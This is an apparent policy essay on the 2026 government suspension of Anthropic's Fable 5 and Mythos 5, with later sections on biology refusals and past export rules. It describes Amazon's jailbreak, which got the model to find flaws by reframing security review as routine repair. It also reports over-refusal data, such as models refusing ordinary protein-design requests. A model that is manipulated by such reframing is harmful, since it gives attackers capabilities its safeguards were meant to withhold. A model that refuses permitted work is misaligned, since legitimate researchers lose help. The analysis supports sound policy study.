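Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports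 that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without further detail. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company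 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that he expected the models back within days, but they were still unavailable that evening.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Many belonged to Glasswing, but John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and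 Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked" (Hiru News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners, so it still needed official agreement after the legal order had ended.

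### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain how this could happen. Officials explained the suspension further in interviews and on social media, giving more than one reason.

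David Sacks, who still advises the president, said the jailbreak was the reason. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown a way past Fable's safeguards, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

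Officials were also worried about who already had the earlier Mythos model. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had used it. Herrera and Nolan, relaying The Washington Post, say the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, named in some reports, said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a telecoms customer soon after the government asked. According to the same report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access during the June talks about the jailbreak. If Chinese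 access was the main worry, a better classifier on Fable 5 could not have solved it, because the telecoms company had received Mythos directly.

A third complaint, which officials made to Axios, was that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. But agencies had until August to design the order's voluntary framework, so in early June there was no process for Anthropic to follow. The company says officials explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company said only that the government had notice and did not object. Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic declined. All of these accounts come from interested parties, several of them unnamed.

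In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who did the evaluation, he named CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and its new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model, but the government has not publicly made that argument.

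Caution was easy to defend on the Friday. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, several companies were calling with warnings, and officials could not yet know whether the jailbreak was narrow or universal. Those reasons hold for the first few days, but they are harder to apply to the following two weeks, when technical staff on both sides had Amazon's evidence.

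### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but did the work when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

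Moussouris regards this as the most useful thing a model can do for a defender. Anthropic also reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code is useful to both maintainers and attackers.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran this test itself, and its main product depended on the claim being tested. Johnson agrees in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that existing models could already scan code and explain how to exploit its flaws.

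The test shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. It can't show what Fable 5 would have done if the same bypass had been used on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's post reports no trial on such code. Anthropic does say that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos and that monitoring would have caught some misuse. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon found, but the government's fear about what a patient attacker might do next remained untested.

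### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published rules. It can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence, using an "is informed" letter. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these letters to control AI models, and access to models, unprecedented. Kessler told the committee that the letters don't necessarily go through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets.

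Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions Lutnick relied on. One applies to military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order shut out every foreign person, even a Japanese power company. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used before.

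Even if those provisions apply, the department has to show that something was exported. Giving controlled "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if it has been "released". Someone who uses Fable 5 types requests and reads answers, but never sees the code or the weights, which stay on the company's servers. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

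The department might reply that a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its outputs, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The journal's rebuttal is that someone can also reverse-engineer a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. The department could also argue that some outputs, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any kind of output.

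Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The controls ended a week later. In late July, Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) still described the law as unsettled.

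Whether access to a model counts as an export affects how quickly defenders can lose it. If it does, an official can send a private letter that cuts off foreign security teams, and foreign staff on American teams, the same day. The legal theory that fits best, a control on the weights alone, would have let ordinary users keep access. But Rozenshtein points out that it might have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

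### Did the order disarm defenders?

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and dozens of colleagues used *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) to ask Lutnick to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories on the first day, SC Media counted 126 early the following week, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, senior security staff at Zoom and Adobe, and a former head of responsible AI at the NSA.

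The signatories wrote that the order took "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They argued that security teams need AI to find flaws in new and old code before adversaries do, and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. They also said that Amazon's results could be reproduced on GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi. They asked that any future rules be based on scientific evaluation, be made through a democratic process and give developers time to fix problems.

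The signatories' expertise gives weight to their claims about defensive work, but less to their claims about Amazon's evidence. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, though Stamos had at least talked to technical staff involved in the dispute.

Critics immediately noticed a tension in the letter, whose signatories said both that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that losing them was dangerous. If other models are nearly as good, defenders could switch to those and lost little. The better Mythos-class models are than the alternatives, the more defenders lost, but the more useful a jailbreak would also have been to an attacker. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

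The actual availability of both models supports Korman's second point. Fable 5 blocked so much security work that professionals joked about its refusals on launch day, and it passed blocked requests to a weaker model. A small company that wanted to scan its code therefore lost little when Fable 5 was suspended. Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 lost more, but they had had access to it for less than a week. Anthropic also said its other models were unaffected, so partners should have kept the older Mythos Preview.

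Ferren makes a broader criticism in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He recalls that the White House had planned to use the months before adversaries caught up to repair as much software as possible, and argues that the order risked wasting that time. He would give the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors also get them, and have the government pay where companies can't. He estimates that Chinese models are three to eight months behind. By that estimate, 18 days is 7 to 20 per cent of the time available, though only a defender who stopped all repairs for the whole period would lose that much.

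Ferren's argument about allies may be stronger. He notes that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the United States is safer if Japanese operators can scan their systems with good tools. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Michael Froman, the Council's president, expects some countries to turn instead to domestic models or open-source ones, largely Chinese, although these alternatives are less capable and carry their own risks (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). A foreign hospital that switched would be less exposed to Washington's decisions but might find fewer of the flaws in its own systems.

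### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only harmless work, while a worse one would unlock harmful behaviour. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's bypass fell within it. British testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing before the release.

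During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and a determined person can try many variations. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defence, and the new classifier does flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the extra false positives, so outsiders can't tell whether blocking the technique was worth them. Fable was among the models that refused to help Hugging Face's responders in July, though it might also have refused under the original safeguards.

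The benefit looks even smaller because blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own test. The new classifier therefore keeps very little from an attacker when the flaws are as easy to find as those in Amazon's report. It can help only where Fable 5 would have found something that Opus misses.

Anthropic also proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The table gives the four criteria. Anthropic published no score for Amazon's bypass, so the last column is an estimate based on the public accounts.

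| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can't do the same | Low, if Anthropic's test is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on the cases shown, otherwise untested |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, with little skill | Mixed: a simple request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique | High after 12 June, when Anthropic described it publicly |

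With a shared scale, both sides would have known what to test in June, which might have shortened the argument but would not have settled it. The proposal has no rule for combining the four scores and no total at which a government should act, and companies that sell the models are writing it. The score for capability gain would also fall as open-weight models improve, so a bypass that looks alarming in June could look trivial by the end of the year.

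Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, share threat intelligence with them before publishing it, and set aside staff and computing power for joint work. Most of this extends testing that the company had accepted for nearly two years, but the pressure behind it is new. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the executive order's pathway. His statement is the best on-the-record support for critics who call the voluntary review a licence in practice.

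### Who gained time?

The suspension shows that an order can take a model away from defenders and can also push a developer to tighten a safeguard. Nobody appears to have published a count of the repairs it delayed or the attacks it prevented, so the episode doesn't show whether the net effect was good or bad.

The exposure-window formula at least shows which facts would determine whether the suspension slowed defenders more than attackers. Approved American partners waited 14 days for Mythos 5, and foreign partners waited longer. The more of their work Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 could do, the shorter their real delay was. Attackers faced a delay close to zero for flaws that any model could find. For harder flaws, the delay was up to 18 days, but only if the bypass would have worked on them and attackers had no other way to find them. Withdrawing Mythos 5 delayed only attackers with stolen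 or improper access, because the model was never available to the public.

Losing a better bug-finder for two weeks probably did not slow repairs by open-source maintainers, who already had a backlog of bug reports from Anthropic. The loss mattered more to companies that fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla does.

Some Glasswing partners were on the government's list of 26 June and got Mythos 5 back that day. Others did not, so researchers could compare how many flaws each group patched over the following weeks. The comparison would be rough, because officials did not choose the list at random and American companies may differ from foreign ones in other ways. Anthropic and its partners have the dates and patch counts, and they could publish totals for each group without revealing any individual flaw.

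The longer-lasting harm may come from what developers do to avoid another suspension. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", and other specialists feared that companies would remove abilities defenders already rely on. Anthropic's new classifier is a small step in that direction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back.

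## Is the answer different for biology?

The June suspension was about hacking, but developers also limit what their models will do in biology. Defenders in that field include vaccine researchers, drug companies and public health laboratories. They work much more slowly than software companies, and attackers need more than a computer.

### Why a vaccine is not like a patch

A software maker can often write a patch in days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was unusually fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. In the exposure-window formula, repairs this slow leave defenders no spare time, so any delay a rule causes attackers helps, while any delay to vaccine research does harm.

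A head start is worth less in biology than in software, though. A vaccine maker can't search the human immune system for flaws and fix them, as a software company can with its own code. It usually needs to know which pathogen it is fighting, so much of its work starts only after doctors detect an outbreak. Governments can prepare earlier by tracking diseases, stocking protective equipment and keeping vaccine factories ready, but little of that requires a frontier model.

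Mistakes are also harder to reverse in biology. An administrator can disconnect a hacked server and restore it from a backup, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. Even a very small cut in the risk of catastrophe can therefore justify a restriction that would be excessive in cybersecurity, though a modest delay to ordinary medicine can count against it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people. A restriction that cuts this chance by a tenth saves 100 lives a year on average. If it also delays by one month a treatment that would save 1,200 lives a year, 100 people die because of the delay, as many as the restriction saves in an average year.

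The restriction also has to reduce the risk. An exploit that a model writes is ready to use, but an attacker with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Blocking the model achieves little if one of those was the main obstacle.

### What AI added for 153 novices

Researchers call the help that a model gives an attacker "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers,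 and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory protocols.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. That difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

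The same statistical analysis put the gain for the whole core sequence at only about 1.3-fold, and the range around that estimate also included no gain. An attacker has to complete every step, so a 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to nearly 2.9-fold if the tasks were independent. They were not, since a capable participant tended to do well throughout.

The trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

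The result is still a useful check on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *RefusalBench*, 2026). Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

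The trial is weaker evidence about the risk today. Hong and colleagues did not make participants obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so real novices would find the work harder. But models have improved much since August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so an attacker can probably now run a model as capable as those in the trial in private. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

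They also did not test people who already had skills and money. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's assessment of its own product, against a threshold it set. If the assessment is right, restrictions on expert-level help matter most, but vaccine researchers want that help too.

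### What refusals cost biologists

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence measured how often models refuse biologists' requests. In May 2026 they gave 19 models 141 requests, mostly about designing proteins. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task but increasingly risky targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a riskier organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Another 15 requests were openly harmful. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models and leaves out the middle level of risk.

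| Model | Human protein (per cent refused) | Regulated pathogen or toxin | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dangerous requests, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them. Biologists therefore lost help with ordinary work, and Weidener and colleagues could not identify any gain in safety, though they did not test whether Opus 4.7 was harder to jailbreak.

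Developers can do better than this. Grok and Gemini refused fewer than 4 per cent of the requests about human proteins and at least 96 per cent of the openly harmful ones. But an attacker would probably hide the purpose, which would make the request look more like those in the middle column. One of those requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues count a refusal there as correct when they rank Grok as the best-calibrated model, but a researcher working on antidotes would call it a false positive.

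As in cybersecurity, companies' own policies seem to cause most refusals. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a developer's home region affected refusals, although their comparison included only one European model. As with security agents, one refusal can halt a chain of automated design work. Meanwhile, an attacker can download DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that refused almost nothing.

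OpenAI vets customers for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery. When it released the model in April 2026, only approved organisations in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit use to approved staff. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. By 11 September OpenAI had made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide, so some foreign researchers had waited up to five months. A subscription alone does not give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

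There is good reason to vet users of this model. OpenAI says that on one set of research tests, its most notable improvement over GPT-5.4 was in designing the DNA and reagents for cloning, a task the models in the novice trial often got wrong. But vetting disadvantages researchers who don't qualify. OpenAI offers them a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, but one of those models, GPT-5.5, refused more than half of the ordinary protein requests in RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues tested it without the plugin.

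### What happened to pathogen research after 2001

The United States has restricted biological defenders before. After anthrax mailings killed five people in 2001, the PATRIOT Act barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories to register and secure those pathogens and submit staff for security checks.

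Dias and colleagues examined the laws' effect on research in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compared the totals with US research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

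| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated pathogens had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, although no new law applied to them. If the same general rise in cost affected *Klebsiella*, anthrax and Ebola research, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

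The laws may not explain all of that either. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the team acknowledged it could not match funding to particular papers. Morse (2015) adds in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that the team did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforces the rules, and had helped design their first version in 1996. Funding also surged after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it on buildings and equipment long before it publishes more. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* points out that some agencies added stricter rules of their own.

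Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least some of the rise. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that laboratories were diverting research money to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that she got clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but that by 2010 a new colleague needed six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory used for training. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier.

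Scientists still published more papers each year, and more institutions took part, because the extra money outweighed the extra cost. A government that restricts biological models could likewise pay to offset some of the harm, though each dollar would buy less research than without the restriction.

The security benefit is harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010, according to Morse, but there might have been none without the laws either. Many of the pathogens occur in nature, where someone with some training could collect them. The anthrax spores mailed in 2001 probably came from a federal laboratory, so the attacker may have been someone with permission to handle them.

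### Checking DNA orders

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, bought three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law at the time prohibited him from owning them, but he had used a forged letterhead to present his home as a laboratory. When he rang to complain about slow delivery, the supplier's staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials unopened in his car.

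Companies that make DNA to order are in a similar position to that supplier. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This screening targets the materials an attacker needs, so it works whichever AI model the attacker used, including an open-weight one. It barely slows defenders, because a company can fill an order for an ordinary human gene immediately and ask questions only about the few orders that match something dangerous. A DNA supplier also knows exactly what it is about to hand over, which a company relying on a classifier does not.

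Existing US pathogen rules cover complete genomes that can produce a listed virus but not shorter sequences of concern, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* says the bill also provides for audits, fines of up to $750,000 and ways to detect a buyer who splits a dangerous order among several companies.

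Security groups and people who want the biotechnology industry to grow both support the bill. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) says many leading US firms already meet such standards. A legal duty would therefore mostly affect the firms that don't, which are the ones an attacker would choose. It would not bind foreign suppliers that sell outside the US.

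Screening has weaknesses that AI could make worse. Weidener and colleagues cite research in which open-source design tools produced altered versions of hazardous proteins that reliably passed screening. Suppliers will have to update their checks as such tools improve. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* itself calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops broader protections. Screening also does nothing to stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or taking one from a laboratory. For those routes, governments still depend on physical security, disease surveillance and models' refusal to give advice that would make a real difference.

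## What did earlier security rules do to defenders and attackers?

The pathogen laws made defensive research more expensive, and nobody could show how much they hindered attackers. Computer security rules have a longer history. Some limited what people could sell, share or look up, while others made organisations fix flaws or disclose breaches. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these rules, but far more often on defenders than on attackers.

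### Encryption weakened for export

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. American companies could sell software abroad only if it used short keys, limited to 512 bits for the step in which a browser and a website agree on a secret. Websites had to work with both the strong browsers sold at home and the weak ones sold abroad, so the designers of SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, included weak "export-grade" options alongside the strong ones. The government loosened the rules in 2000, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, but many server operators left the weak options on so that old browsers could still connect.

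Specialists had three reasons to think these leftovers were harmless, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). A browser and a server were supposed to choose the strongest method they shared, few servers were thought to still offer the weak options, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection looked like too much work.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used bugs in several major browsers. It let someone who controlled the network between a user and a website force the two to use a weak key. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted one. One group broke the key of the NSA's public website, which cost about $100 according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The group could then insert content into the site, but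 could not use the key to enter the agency's own network.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to track the repairs. The share of servers with browser-trusted certificates that accepted weak keys soon fell from 36.7 per cent to 6.5 per cent, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6 per cent to 8.5 per cent. A week after the announcement, the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs service. They were exposed because of a rule meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, which officials had relaxed 15 years earlier.

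The second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targets Diffie-Hellman, a method in which both sides use the same large prime number p and base g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server does the same with its own secret b. Each side then combines its secret with the other's message to get the remainder when g^(ab) is divided by p, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has to work out a or b to get the key, and this gets much harder as p gets longer.

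In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain how Logjam gets around the long primes. The attacker changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and the server replies with a 512-bit prime. The server signs this reply, but the signature doesn't cover which version the server chose, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and the browser accepts it. The attacker then has to find the server's secret before the connection times out.

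Most of that calculation depends only on the prime, p, so an attacker can do it in advance. The researchers needed a week of computing for each prime, and then about 70 seconds for each connection. Breaking 1,000 connections that shared a prime would therefore take a week and 19 hours, instead of the 19 years it would take if each connection needed its own week of computing. In March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains, or about 45,000 sites, accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and 92 per cent of those sites used one of two primes.

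The weak options had also spread beyond ordinary websites. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found more than a million mail-server hosts that used the 512-bit size. The Australian state of New South Wales allowed online voting in its March 2015 election, and the voting site relied on an outside server that accepted export-grade keys. Researchers who already knew about Logjam could have attacked any voter's session, according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015).

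The scans are good evidence that the export rules exposed defenders, because they counted the servers that still had the 512-bit limit, which came straight from the rules. The evidence of harm is weaker. The scans did not count real attacks, and Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was poorly suited to ordinary criminals, who seldom control the network between a user and a website, but very well suited to an intelligence service. The scans also could not measure what American agencies had gained in the 1990s by reading foreign messages. Server operators share the blame, since they could have removed the weak options years earlier.

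Removing them has still taken a long time. A third attack, DROWN, affected a quarter of popular sites in 2016, according to the same lecture slides. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) concluded that the rules had weakened the protocols' design enough to harm people using modern encryption. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of web encryption, was still checking domains for signs of FREAK and Logjam that July.

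### Controls on hacking tools and domain records

In December 2013, the roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They wanted to stop surveillance companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as programs that evade or defeat a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions, a definition that covers most exploits. The controls applied to the systems that create and deliver such programs and to the technology for developing them. A researcher in Texas who sent a German software maker a detailed account of how to exploit its product might therefore have needed an export licence.

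When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar export controls in May 2015, security companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile, and the department went back to renegotiate the text. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew its support from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was legally difficult to move exploits across borders. Such contests pay people to demonstrate flaws, which the makers then fix. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

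The objections were specific, and the exemptions suggest that governments accepted them, but objections are a poor measure of the damage the rule did. Counts of the flaws that researchers kept to themselves between 2013 and 2017 and of the spyware sales that the controls stopped would be better evidence. Without the sales count, critics can show that the rule was badly drafted but not that it did more harm than good.

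Another American restriction had a clearer effect. The US government keeps a list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites earlier research which found that firms reported significantly fewer software flaws after being added to the list. Their reports had helped to secure products that people use worldwide.

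The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had the side effect of hiding domain records that investigators used to block fraudulent websites. Until 2018, anyone could look up who had registered most internet domains, with an email address and telephone number, in a public directory called WHOIS. An investigator who found one fraudulent website could search for other domains with the same contact details and block them, sometimes before the attacker used them. Even false details helped if the attacker reused them. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, let registrars hide most of this information. The law protects only people, but ICANN's rules let registrars hide companies' details too. Registrars risked large fines for publishing too much but none for publishing too little. AI developers have a similar incentive, because they risk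 more from a jailbreak than from a needless refusal.

Investigators said in surveys that their work became slower, but they had an interest in getting the records back, and surveys cannot measure how many more attacks succeeded. The old directory had also helped attackers, who could take names and addresses from it for fraud or harassment. In the exposure-window formula, the change lengthened R for investigators without giving attackers any new capability, so it probably hurt defence, though by an unknown amount.

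### When the state hears about a flaw first

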